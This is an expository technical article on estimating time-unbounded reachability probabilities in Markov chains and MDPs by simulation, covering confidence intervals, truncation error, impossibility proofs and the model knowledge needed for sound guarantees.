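# Checking time-unbounded properties of stochastic systems by simulation

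## What an unbounded property asks of a simulation

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a random system is to behave in a given way. An analyst writes an executable model of the system, a computer simulates it many times, and the share of simulations that show the behaviour is the estimate. Engineers have applied the method to hardware, biology and computer security, often because the model had too many states for an exact calculation. The method is simple as long as every simulation ends with a clear answer. But many questions about a system, such as whether it ever fails, have no time limit, and a finite simulation may leave them unanswered however long it runs.

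### Chains, runs and properties

The standard model is the discrete-time Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, an initial state, and for each state a list of probabilities, adding up to 1, for the next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state. A run is one simulated execution from the initial state. It may be infinite, in which case a computer can produce only its beginning.

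A simple example is a chain with three states: a start, a goal and a dead end. From the start, the system moves to the goal with probability 0.1, stays where it is with probability 0.4, and moves to the dead end with probability 0.5. The dead end leads only back to itself. The goal can be treated the same way, because the outcome of a run is settled once it reaches the goal.

The transition graph, or topology, of such a chain shows which states can follow which, without the probabilities. Here it has arrows from the start to all three states, and one loop each at the goal and the dead end. The minimum transition probability, p_min, is the smallest nonzero probability of any single step, here 0.1. A bottom strongly connected component (BSCC) is a set of states that can all reach one another and that a run never leaves once inside. The goal and the dead end are each a BSCC of one state, but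 the start is not, because a run can leave it. A BSCC can also be large, for instance a thousand states among which the system circulates forever. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) point out in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that every run of a finite chain ends up in some BSCC with probability 1. From then on, the run keeps returning to every state in that BSCC.

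A goal state is one that makes the property true once a run reaches it, and reachability is the property "a goal state eventually occurs". Reachability is a special case of unbounded until, "A holds until B occurs", which sets no limit on when B must occur. An example is "the temperature stays in range until the reactor has shut down". If the temperature leaves the range first, the property is false for that run, and the run can stop. A model checker can therefore treat every state in which both A and B fail as a dead end, which reduces the problem to reachability.

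Daca and colleagues contrast reaching a state in the first 1,000 steps with reaching it in any number of steps. The limit of 1,000 is a horizon, the number of steps that the analyst simulates or makes a claim about. In the three-state chain both probabilities are easy to work out. Let x be the probability of ever reaching the goal from the start. On the first step, the system reaches the goal with probability 0.1 or stays put with probability 0.4, in which case its chance of reaching the goal is still x. So x = 0.1 + 0.4x, which gives x = 1/6. The probability of reaching the goal within n steps is (1 − 0.4ⁿ)/6, which is 0.1 after one step, 0.14 after two and 0.16665 after ten. By step 1,000 the difference from 1/6 is negligible.

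That happens to be true for these numbers. If the same chain were a thousand times slower, it would have probability 0.0001 of moving to the goal at each step, 0.0005 of moving to the dead end and 0.9994 of staying put. The chance of ever reaching the goal would still be 1/6, because the two exits keep their ratio of one to five, but the chance of reaching it within 1,000 steps would be only 0.075.

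### Simulation as repeated yes/no trials

Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe each simulation as a trial that yields 1 if the run satisfies the property and 0 if it does not. Independent runs of the same model are then like tosses of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, where p is the probability that a run satisfies the property. If k of n runs satisfy it, the natural estimate of p is k/n, and the analyst must then work out how far off that estimate might be.

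Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, gave an interval for this purpose that is still widely used. Let δ be the error probability the analyst will tolerate. The lower limit is the value of p at which the probability of k or more successes is δ/2, and the upper limit is the value at which the probability of k or fewer is δ/2. Software computes the lower limit as the δ/2 quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit as the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k), except that the lower limit is 0 when k = 0 and the upper limit is 1 when k = n. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), three successes in ten trials, an example from Park and Leemis, give an interval from 0.0667 to 0.652. A thousand trials without a success give an interval from 0 to 0.0037.

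Often the analyst wants to fix the precision first and then ask how many runs it takes. A bound that Masashi Okamoto proved in 1959 answers this directly. The chance that the estimate exceeds p by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), and the same holds for falling short by ε. Setting each of these to δ/2 and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, Okamoto's bound requires 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate that the Clopper-Pearson interval needs only 9,701 for the same precision, even in the worst case, and they advise against Okamoto's bound for that reason. Under Okamoto's bound, halving the error ε quadruples the number of runs, and going from 95% to 99.9% confidence roughly doubles it. The number does not depend on the size of the model.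 Daca and colleagues compare this to opinion polls, whose precision depends on how many people are asked, not on the country's population.

A result of this kind, within ε of the true value with at least the stated confidence, has a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The confidence describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use. If many analysts repeated it at 95% confidence, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true value, but none could tell from the interval alone whether theirs did.

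A procedure is sound if its stated confidence level holds for every system within its assumptions, at the actual sample size and not only in the limit of very many runs. Many familiar procedures are not sound, including the textbook normal interval (the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors). If an event has probability 1/1,000, there is about a 61% chance that it never occurs in 500 runs, in which case the estimated standard error is zero and the "95% interval" is the single point 0. For a closely related problem, estimating an average that depends on one rare and large reward, Budde and colleagues found that a nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true value about 39% of the time. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, list several other popular intervals that reach their stated confidence only on average over all values of the probability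 p. The Clopper-Pearson interval reaches it for every p, but is somewhat wider than necessary for many values of p.

All of this assumes that each run gives a correct yes or no. Legay and Delahaye state that every experiment must give its result in a finite amount of time, which in general restricts the method to bounded properties. Checking whether an event occurs within 1,000 steps trivially meets this condition, but checking whether it ever occurs does not.

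### Five runs in six that never end

The obvious program simulates the original three-state chain until it reaches the goal, records a 1, and starts again. A run leaves the start state after 1.7 steps on average. One run in six goes to the goal and finishes. The other five go to the dead end, where the program keeps simulating steps from the dead end to itself forever. The chance that ten runs in a row all finish is about one in 60 million. Setting a time limit and discarding the runs that exceed it is worse, because every remaining run has reached the goal, so the estimate is 1 instead of 1/6.

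The drawing shows which state is a dead end, but the simulator has only the sequence of states so far. A repeated state is weak evidence that a run is stuck, because the start state repeats too. In the slow version of the chain, 55% of runs are still in the start state after 1,000 steps. Each of these runs still has a one in six chance of reaching the goal, but without the transition graph its record looks just like that of a run that is stuck for good.

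Daca and colleagues give a case with a larger trap. Half of all runs reach the goal state r, and the other half enter a pair of states, t and u, and move back and forth between them, so the true probability of reaching r is 0.5. A run that has visited t and u several times seems to have settled there, but the observations do not exclude a rare transition from u to r. If one existed, every trapped run would eventually take it, and the probability would be 1. The transition can be arbitrarily improbable, and so arbitrarily hard to observe, without changing its effect on the answer.

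### "Reached" and "never reached"

A finite run can show that the goal was reached, but it cannot by itself show that the goal never will be. This limit is familiar from runtime verification, the practice of watching a system while it operates. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) write in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that if the property is that a good state eventually occurs, observation can stop as soon as one does, because the property is confirmed. If the property is that a bad state never occurs, observation can stop as soon as one does, because the property is refuted. Properties that a finite observation can confirm are called co-safety properties, and those that a finite observation can refute are called safety properties. Reachability is a co-safety property, and its negation, that the goal is never reached, is a safety property.

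A finite observation can settle an unbounded property when it is combined with a fact about the system's structure. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the example of a system that emits the signal p for a while, then either r or an error e once, then p forever. As long as only p has appeared, a monitor for "no error ever occurs" has to return "unknown". Once r appears, it can return "true", because the description of the system rules out any later error. No amount of observation could have established this without that description. In a Markov chain, the corresponding fact is that the run has entered a BSCC with no goal state.

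A run is undecided if the simulator stops it before it has either reached the goal or been shown unable to reach it. "Goal" is the technical term for the state in question, even if that state is undesirable. Most of the difficulty in checking unbounded properties is deciding what to do with undecided runs, and the problem is most acute when the goal is a catastrophe. *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* (2019) describes a common routine that generates each run up to a maximum length and scores it 1 if the property held and 0 otherwise, so undecided runs score 0. This understates how well the system works when the goal is desirable, such as a message arriving, and that error is on the cautious side, but when the goal is a meltdown, every run that has not yet melted down is counted as safe.

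This mistake can produce an estimate of 0 for a probability that is actually 1. Suppose a system fails with probability one in a million at every step, so it is certain to fail eventually. If we simulate it 1,000 times for 1,000 steps each, there is about a 37% chance that we see no failures. The Clopper-Pearson interval is then 0 to 0.0037, which contains the true probability of failure within 1,000 steps (about 0.001) but is far below the probability of ever failing.

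*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a coin. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 if it has none, and no finite run of tails can show which is the case. With a bounded property, a small error about the coin causes only a small error in the answer. If the chance of heads per toss rises from zero to one in a billion, the chance of heads within 1,000 tosses rises from zero to about one in a million, but the probability of eventually getting heads jumps from 0 to 1.

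### Too few runs, and runs that are too short

An estimate of an unbounded property can therefore be wrong for two separate reasons. If there are too few runs, k/n may differ by chance from the probability it estimates. Clopper-Pearson and the sample-size formula control this statistical error, and more runs reduce it. If the runs are too short, k/n may accurately estimate the probability of reaching the goal by the horizon at which the simulator cuts the runs, but that probability is lower than the probability of ever reaching the goal. The difference is the truncation error, which is the probability that the goal is reached only after the horizon.

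The slow chain shows the difference between sampling error and truncation error. An analyst who simulates 18,445 runs of 1,000 steps and scores the undecided ones as 0 will, with at least 95% confidence, report a figure within 0.01 of 0.075. The true answer to the unbounded question is 0.167. A million runs of the same length would estimate 0.075 to another decimal place but leave the truncation error of 0.092 unchanged. Longer runs would reduce that error, to about 0.0004 at 10,000 steps, but the analyst knows this only because the transition probabilities are available to calculate it.

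Simulation output alone does not show how likely a run is to reach the goal after the simulation stops. Methods can deal with this by cutting runs at a fixed length, stopping them at random, or detecting when the goal can no longer be reached, but each needs some outside knowledge of the model to be sound. Kueffner and colleagues state that a PAC guarantee for unbounded reachability is impossible in general when neither the transition graph nor a positive lower bound on p_min is known.

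## What must be known about the model before sampling

Simulation alone cannot answer a question about unbounded time. Proving this requires only two systems that look alike for the full length of the simulation, and the proof also shows what kind of knowledge would distinguish them.

### Two systems, one record

Both systems have two states, working and failed. The first keeps working forever. The second fails with probability p > 0 at each step. As with the coin in the first section, the chance of ever failing is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second, however small p is.

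Suppose an analyst simulates N steps, divided into runs in any way, and sees no failure. A system that never fails produces this record with probability 1, and a system that fails with probability p at each step produces it with probability (1 − p)^N. The ratio of these probabilities is all the evidence the record contains about which system is running. For a million steps and p = 10⁻⁹, the second probability is 0.999, so the record is almost no evidence for the safe system. More steps do not help as long as p is unknown, because for every N some p is small enough to bring the ratio back to 0.999. For a trillion steps, p = 10⁻¹⁵ is small enough.

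To turn this into a proof, suppose that some procedure takes at most N steps and returns, for every system, an estimate within 0.4 of the true value with confidence at least 1 − δ. On the safe system, its estimate must be 0.4 or less with probability at least 1 − δ. On the failing system, it sees the same uneventful record with probability (1 − p)^N, and then it behaves in the same way. Its estimate there is therefore 0.4 or less with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − p)^N. But the true value for the failing system is 1, so such an estimate is an error, and its probability may not exceed δ. This gives

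(1 − p)^N ≤ δ/(1 − δ).

At 95% confidence the right-hand side is 1/19, so N must be at least about 2.94/p. This means 2.9 million steps for p = 10⁻⁶ and 2.9 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. No fixed N is large enough for every p. The argument works for any permitted error below 0.5, because the acceptable estimates for the two systems then do not overlap.

A procedure whose stopping time depends on the simulation results does no better. To give an answer on the safe system, it must eventually stop there, so there is some number of steps N that it exceeds with a probability of at most 1%. The same proof then works with 0.99 − δ in place of 1 − δ.

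### The theorem for temporal-logic objectives

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an unknown environment. The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a Markov chain with choices. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. The objective is a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for properties of infinite runs with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

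An LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some horizon H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "The alarm stays off for 100 steps" is finitary, but "the alarm never sounds" is not. A formula is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm can, in every environment and with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it uses may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

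The proof uses two environments with a start state g, a good state h and a bad state q, and the objective "eventually h". In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h with probability p and action 2 leads from g to q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second environment the two actions swap roles. An agent that always picks the right action reaches h with probability 1. However, the success probabilities of any one policy in the two environments add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is near-optimal in both. Until the agent has left g at least once, the two environments produce identical samples, and in at least one of them the algorithm then picks a good policy with probability at most 1/2. All N samples stay in g with probability at least (1 − p)^N. The algorithm therefore fails in one of the environments with probability at least half of that, which must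 not exceed δ, so

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 2,300 samples if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is 10⁻⁶. It grows without limit as p shrinks, but the permitted sample size does not depend on p, so no algorithm qualifies.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every other non-finitary formula by showing that each one has a loop. A run that repeats the loop forever gets one verdict, but a run that leaves after any finite number of repetitions can get the opposite verdict. They label the states of the two environments to match this loop, so that the formula behaves like "eventually h". For the converse, they reduce each finitary formula to maximising a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which a PAC algorithm already existed.

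The theorem applies even to algorithms that can sample a step from any state they choose. Yang and colleagues tested fifteen combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms on the two-environment problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose as p fell. Users of these algorithms do not know p, so they cannot tell how many samples are enough.

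*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proved a weaker result at about the same time. It showed that no PAC algorithm exists for safety objectives as a class, so at least one such objective is not learnable, and it noted that a modified proof covers reachability. The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each non-finitary formula separately, so it shows exactly where the boundary between learnable and unlearnable objectives lies.

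Both results are about choosing a policy. A Markov chain has only one policy, so an algorithm needs no samples to find it, and neither theorem limits how well an analyst can estimate a probability in the chain. The argument about the two systems above is the one that applies to statistical model checking of a chain.

A guarantee is possible if the objective gives little weight to the distant future. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, dropped the condition that the sample size be polynomial and proved that an objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition. Reachability does not, because two runs can agree for a million steps and then one can score 0 and the other 1. An analyst could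 make reachability learnable by giving a run that first reaches the goal at step k a score of 0.99^k, but if the goal state is a catastrophe, reaching it at step 1,000 would count for only 0.00004.

### White, grey and black boxes

Kueffner and colleagues classify the assumptions in the literature by what the analyst can sample and what they know about the transitions. Under the strongest sampling assumption, the analyst can start a simulation in any state. More commonly, every simulation starts in the initial state, which makes rarely visited regions hard to sample. Under the weakest assumption, the analyst has only a fixed set of past observations.

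The analyst's knowledge of the transitions falls into four cases. In a white box, the analyst knows every transition probability. In a grey box, the analyst knows which transitions exist but not how probable they are. In a black box, the analyst knows neither, but has a positive lower bound on p_min. In the fourth case, the analyst knows nothing about the transitions, and the impossibility proof above applies.

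Some methods make a weaker grey-box assumption, under which the analyst knows only how many successors each state has. The analyst can use this number to tell when sampling has found all of a state's successors. Until then, the analyst cannot rule out a path from that state to the goal through an unseen successor.

With enough samples, the analyst can treat a black-box model as a grey-box one. The analyst sets aside part of the permitted error probability and uses it to compute lower confidence limits on the probabilities of the successors seen so far. When the limits for a state add up to more than 1 − p_min, the state has no other successors, because any other would have a probability of at least p_min. Once this holds for every state encountered, the analyst has recovered the graph with known confidence.

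### What each kind of knowledge buys

In the two-system example, an assumption helps if it excludes failing systems with a very small p. The transition graph does this by showing whether the working state has an arrow to the failed state, which settles the answer without simulation. In a larger model, the graph shows which states cannot reach the goal, so the simulator can end a run with a definite "no" when it enters one of them.

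An analyst who knows the graph can get a sound answer by waiting for every run to end, but cannot tell beforehand how many steps that will take. Suppose a system eventually either fails or shuts down safely, one outcome is nine times as likely as the other, and each step has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the run. The eventual failure probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, but the graph is the same in both cases, and a million steps will probably produce neither outcome.

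A lower bound on p_min excludes small values of p. If p is at least 0.001, about 3,000 uneventful steps are enough to reject the failing system at 95% confidence. In larger models, the analyst applies the same reasoning to any set of states in which a run seems to have settled. For p_min = 0.01, Daca and colleagues calculate that around 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence that the set has no exit. The bound may be lower than the true p_min, which requires more simulation, but it must not be higher. If the analyst assumes 0.001 and the true value is one in a million, the failing system will still produce 3,000 uneventful steps with probability 0.997.

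A bound on p_min for the real system does not automatically hold for a model estimated from data. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) points out that an estimated transition may have an arbitrarily small probability. But if every estimate is within p_min/2 of the true probability, each real transition has probability at least p_min/2 in the estimated model, and the proof can use that value instead.

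With p_min alone, a simulator can recognise a trap once a run is in it, but the analyst still has no limit on the length of runs. An upper bound on the number of states provides one. In a chain with n states, if a run can still reach the goal, some path leads there in fewer than n steps and has probability at least p_min^n. Budde and colleagues prove that these two bounds are enough for sound estimates even of expected rewards, but also show why the approach is impractical. For a chain with five states, p_min = 0.05, rewards of at most 1 per state and a permitted error of 1, their formula requires a horizon of more than 10⁸ blocks of five steps each. The limit is much lower if the analyst knows that the goal is never more than a few steps away. When the goal is at most D steps from every state, *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* bounds the expected time to reach it by D/(p_min^D),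 which is 24,000 steps for D = 3 and p_min = 0.05.

The second eigenvalue and the mixing time both describe how quickly a chain settles into its long-run behaviour. In the three-state chain of the first section, the probability of reaching the goal within n steps was (1 − 0.4ⁿ)/6. The 0.4 is the transition matrix's largest eigenvalue below 1, and in the slow version of the chain it is 0.9994. The closer this number is to 1, the more slowly the truncation error shrinks as runs get longer, so an analyst who knows it can use it to choose a horizon. However, Daca and colleagues note that computing the eigenvalue is as hard as the verification problem itself, and Kueffner and colleagues say the same of the mixing time. A bound on the mixing time derived only from the model's size grows exponentially with that size.

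An analyst can also use an upper bound on the average number of steps to the goal, counting only runs that reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) calls this average the expected conditional distance. If it is at most L, cutting runs off after 2(L + 1)/ε steps changes the reachability probability by at most ε/2. In the failing system of the two-system example, this average is 1/p, the smallest transition probability is p (as long as p is at most 1/2) and the relevant eigenvalue is 1 − p, so a bound on any of these quantities amounts to a lower bound on p. In larger models they can differ widely, and one may be much easier to bound than another.

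### Protocols, chemical models and learned systems

These assumptions are most credible for a protocol that engineers have written in a modelling language. The random choices appear in the model's text as coin tosses and loss rates. Daca and colleagues note that for PRISM, a widely used modelling language and tool, an analyst can infer a bound on p_min without constructing the state space. Budde and colleagues add that the text usually yields a bound on the number of states as well. The text also determines the graph, but building the graph of a large model may require the very computation that simulation was meant to avoid. If the protocol gives up after a fixed number of retries, the length of a run is also limited.

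A designed protocol can still have a very small p_min. In the experiments of Daca and colleagues, p_min is 0.0078 for a Bluetooth model but 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ for a self-stabilising ring of 21 processes, in which one step can combine 21 fair coin tosses. These values describe only the models, so if a real network has a rare fault that its model omits, the proof does not cover it.

For chemical reaction models, Daca and colleagues consider a bound on p_min a light assumption, because chemists typically know bounds on the reaction rates. The probability that a given reaction comes next depends on how many molecules of each kind are present, so the analyst also needs bounds on those numbers. The list of reactions gives the graph, since each reaction changes the molecule counts by fixed amounts, but the list contains only the reactions the modeller thought of. The second eigenvalue and the expected time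 to reach a rare state are rarely available without solving the model.

Kueffner and colleagues regard the black box as the slightly weaker assumption, because it requires only one number, while the grey box requires information about every state. But they say the grey box may be weaker when probabilities depend on uncertain outside forces, as error rates do, because an engineer may know which errors can occur without having a good lower bound on how often they occur.

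None of these facts is easy to obtain for a learned system. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, observe that p_min, the mixing time and the expected distance to the goal are all typically unknown in reinforcement learning. The same difficulty arises with language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses reachability in Markov chains to study their harmful output. A language model's final layer normally gives every token a positive probability. The graph is then easy to state, but it shows only that any text can follow any other, and p_min may be too small to help.

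A developer can ensure that p_min is at least 0.01 for the choice of token by never sampling tokens with a probability below, say, 1%. This guarantees nothing about the behaviour of users or other software the model interacts with. The reasoning from repeated visits would still not apply, because the state includes the text so far, which keeps growing, so no state is ever visited twice.

### Seeing the whole state

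All of these methods assume that the analyst can see exactly which state the system is in. Kueffner and colleagues note that none of them applies if the system reveals only whether the goal has occurred. For MDPs in which the agent sees only part of the state, infinite-horizon questions are undecidable in general (no algorithm can answer all of them), even if the agent knows the underlying structure. In an MDP, the analyst must also know every available action, since a single untried action can change the answer completely.

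A program might display "OK" at every step while a hidden counter rises, then fail when the counter reaches one million. The program is deterministic, so every transition has probability 1 and p_min is 1. An analyst who treats the display as the state sees "OK" follow "OK" and wrongly concludes, with apparent certainty, that the program can never leave that state. If the analyst could see the counter, they would find a new state at every step and have no reason to think that the program had settled.

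### What remains without any assumption

An analyst who knows nothing about the transitions can give a lower bound on the probability of eventually reaching the goal. If undecided runs score 0, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit is a sound lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal by the horizon. It is also a sound lower bound on the probability of ever reaching the goal, because that probability is at least as large.

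Budde and colleagues introduced the term "limit-PAC" for lower bounds that also become accurate as the number of samples grows. At every sample size, the bound must lie at or below the true mean with at least the stated confidence. For every ε, there must also be a sample size beyond which the bound also lies within ε of the true mean, again with that confidence.

They stated this for expected rewards, where the difficulty is similar. Sampling may always miss a rare, enormous reward, so samples alone give no upper bound on the mean. They can give a lower bound, because rewards are never negative and there is no extreme low value to miss. Their procedure computes this bound by setting the largest values in the sample to zero before averaging. With 1,000 runs at 95% confidence, these are the top 4.3%. On 44 benchmark problems, each tenfold increase in the number of runs reduced the distance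 between the bound and the true value by a factor of 2.6 on average.

To get the same kind of bound for eventual reachability, the analyst must simulate longer runs as well as more of them, for example k runs of k steps each. For the slow three-state chain, 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps typically give a lower bound of about 0.06, and 10,000 runs of 10,000 steps give about 0.16. The second bound is close to the true value of 0.167, but the analyst cannot tell this from the simulations. The figures would be the same for a system in which every run that had not yet reached the goal did so around step one billion, and the true value for that system would be 1.

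Learning algorithms can also converge to the right answer without indicating when they have done so. Alur and colleagues had left open whether any algorithm converges in the limit for all LTL objectives. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and colleagues (2024) with the first such result and give a more direct algorithm for reachability. In stage k, the algorithm sets its guess for p_min to 1/2^k. It also halves the permitted error and the permitted failure probability from each stage to the next. Once the guess is no larger than the true p_min, each stage has a PAC guarantee. Because the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a policy that is not optimal.

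This guarantee is certain to hold from some stage on, but the algorithm never identifies that stage. If the true p_min is 0.001, the guess is low enough from stage 10, and if it is 10⁻⁹, from stage 30. Before then, the algorithm may wrongly conclude that a very rare exit does not exist and return the same wrong answer many times in a row. Finding a good policy can take far less simulation than establishing how good it is. In tests on nine benchmarks, the policies stopped improving by stage 2 in the median case. On the one benchmark that Palasamudram and colleagues discuss in detail, the upper and lower bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

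The usefulness of a lower bound depends on whether the goal is an event to be achieved or avoided. If the goal is that a message arrives, a lower bound of 0.16 means users can rely on at least that probability of delivery. If the goal is a catastrophe, a lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous without any assumption about the transitions, but showing that the system is safe enough requires an upper bound. After any number of runs without a failure, the lower bound is 0, which holds for every system, and the only sound upper bound is 1 unless the analyst knows more about the model.

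## Cutting runs at a fixed length and accounting for the error

The simplest way to end a simulation is to choose a horizon H in advance and stop every run after H steps. If the simulator scores undecided runs as 0, the result supports only a lower bound on the probability of ever reaching the goal. To get an upper bound too, the analyst has to count the undecided runs separately and allow for all of them reaching the goal later.

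### Counting the undecided runs twice

At step H, the analyst sorts the n runs into three groups. The first contains the r runs that have reached the goal. The second contains the trapped runs, which can no longer reach it, for example because the transition graph has no path from their current state to the goal. The remaining u runs are undecided.

The probability p of ever reaching the goal is at least the probability of reaching it by step H, estimated by r/n. It is at most the probability of not being trapped by step H, estimated by (r + u)/n. The analyst computes the lower Clopper-Pearson limit for r successes and the upper limit for r + u successes. If each limit is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, the interval between them contains p with at least 95% confidence. If the simulator recognises traps only with high probability, part of the 5% allowed for error must cover mistakes in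 recognising them.

Suppose that out of 10,000 runs, 120 reach the goal, 9,000 are trapped and 880 are undecided. The lower limit for 120 successes is 0.010 and the upper limit for 1,000 successes is 0.106, so p lies between these limits. If the proportions stayed the same, more runs of the same length would only shrink the interval towards 0.012 to 0.100, because 8.8% of the runs would still be undecided. Only longer runs or more knowledge of the model can reduce that part of the width. Zapreev (2008), in *Model Checking Markov Chains*, derived confidence intervals for unbounded until in continuous-time chains from probabilities at a limited simulation depth, and analysed how they depend on the number of runs and the depth.

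Dropping the undecided runs can make the estimate far too low. Dividing the 120 failures by the remaining 9,120 runs gives 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.016. Suppose a system shuts down safely at the first step with probability 0.9 and otherwise enters a worn state, where at each step it fails with probability 0.000128 and otherwise stays worn. After 1,000 steps, about 12% of the worn systems have failed, so 10,000 runs produce roughly the counts above. Every worn system fails eventually, so the true probability of failure is 0.1, more than six times the upper end of the interval.

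Dropping the undecided runs gives the right answer only if they would go on to succeed in the same proportion as the decided ones. This holds for the slow three-state chain from the first section, because at every step it leaves its start state for the goal or the dead end in a ratio of one to five. An analyst cannot tell from the counts at a single horizon whether it holds for another system.

### A horizon from p_min and the number of states

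If the analyst cannot recognise traps, every unfinished run is undecided and the upper limit may be close to 1. The analyst can instead prove, before simulating, that few runs can reach the goal after step H. If the truncation error is at most τ, the analyst can score all unfinished runs as 0, compute the usual interval for r successes and add τ to its upper end.

For a chain with S states and minimum transition probability p_min, the truncation error is at most

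(1 − p_min^S)^⌊H/S⌋,

where ⌊H/S⌋ is the number of complete blocks of S steps before the horizon. To see why, recall that a run that can still reach the goal has a chance of at least p_min^S of doing so within the next S steps. A run that first reaches the goal after step H could still reach it at the start of every earlier block, but missed this chance each time. In a Markov chain, the probability of a miss in one block does not depend on what happened in earlier blocks except through the present state, so the bounds for the blocks multiply.

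With five states and p_min = 0.05, the chance of success per block is only guaranteed to be at least 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Reducing the truncation error to 0.01 then takes 14.7 million blocks by the formula, or about 7.4 × 10⁷ steps per run. With ten states it takes 4.7 × 10¹⁴ steps, or more than five days per run at a billion steps per second.

The horizon is this long partly because the proof uses longer blocks than necessary. The shortest path to the goal has at most S − 1 steps, so the analyst can use blocks of four steps instead of five, which reduces the horizon for the five-state chain to 2.9 million. If every state that can reach the goal can do so within two steps, blocks of two steps are enough and the horizon is 3,680.

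But some chains really are this slow. For example, a lock might open after four correct guesses in a row, where each guess is correct with probability 0.05 and a wrong one sends the run back to the start. This chain has five states, and the lock takes 168,420 steps to open on average. To miss only 1% of the successes, the horizon must be about 780,000 steps. Requiring one more correct guess multiplies both figures by about 20. Budde and colleagues likewise note that 1/p_min^S is often a coarse bound on how long a chain takes to reach its goal but is tight for some chains. Daca and colleagues consider horizons computed this way highly impractical, because the calculation uses no information observed during a run.

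### A horizon from the expected time to the goal

Suppose instead that the analyst knows an upper bound L on the average number of steps that successful runs take to reach the goal. If a fraction f of these runs take more than H steps, they contribute at least fH to the average, so f is at most L/H (Markov's inequality). The truncation error is p times f, so it is also at most L/H, and a horizon of L/ε keeps it below ε.

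*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* applies the same argument to games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to avoid it, and obtains a horizon of 2(L + 1)/ε. The factor of 2 leaves half of the permitted error for learning the strategies. The 1 is added to L because the expected conditional distance is defined using the lowest average that the first player's best strategies can approach, and possibly no strategy attains it exactly.

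One of its examples shows how a short horizon can reverse a decision. The player who wants to avoid the target has two options. One leads to the target with probability 0.8 and to safety with probability 0.2. The other leads to the target with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise changes nothing. Over 100 steps, the second option looks much safer, with about a 10% chance of reaching the target, but over unlimited time it is certain to reach it. The first option looks better only when the horizon exceeds about 1,600 steps. The expected conditional distance of this game is 1,001, so for ε = 0.1 the formula gives a horizon of 20,040 steps, which is long enough.

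The bound L/H shrinks slowly as H grows, because Markov's inequality allows for a few extremely late successes. If L bounds the average from every state that can reach the goal, not only from the initial state, the analyst can get a tighter bound by applying the inequality repeatedly. Of the runs that will eventually succeed, at most half need more than 2L steps. At most half of those need more than another 2L steps, and so on. After seven rounds, or 14L steps, fewer than 1% remain, whereas a single application of the inequality requires 100L steps.

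Calculating the horizon requires a value for L. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games* derives the general bound L ≤ (1/p_min)^S. For the five-state example, this bound is 3.2 million, which gives a longer horizon than the block argument. Better estimates require more information about the particular model, and the paper leaves them to future work. Using the average length of the successful runs in a simulation instead is unsafe, because it leaves out the late successes that the bound has to cover.

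### A horizon from the second eigenvalue

Lassaigne and Peyronnet (2008), in *Probabilistic verification and approximation*, use λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value, to estimate how long runs must be in chains that have no fixed period and in which every state can reach every other. After k steps, the distribution over states differs from its long-run limit by a term of order k^(m−1)|λ₂|^k, where m is the multiplicity of λ₂. If m is 1, the number of steps needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to ln(1/ε).

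This result is hard to turn into a concrete horizon for reachability because it does not specify a constant that depends on the chain. It also does not apply directly to chains with traps. In a finite chain without traps, where every state can reach every other, a run reaches any goal with probability 1 anyway. With traps, the relevant number is the largest eigenvalue of the part of the matrix that covers the undecided states.

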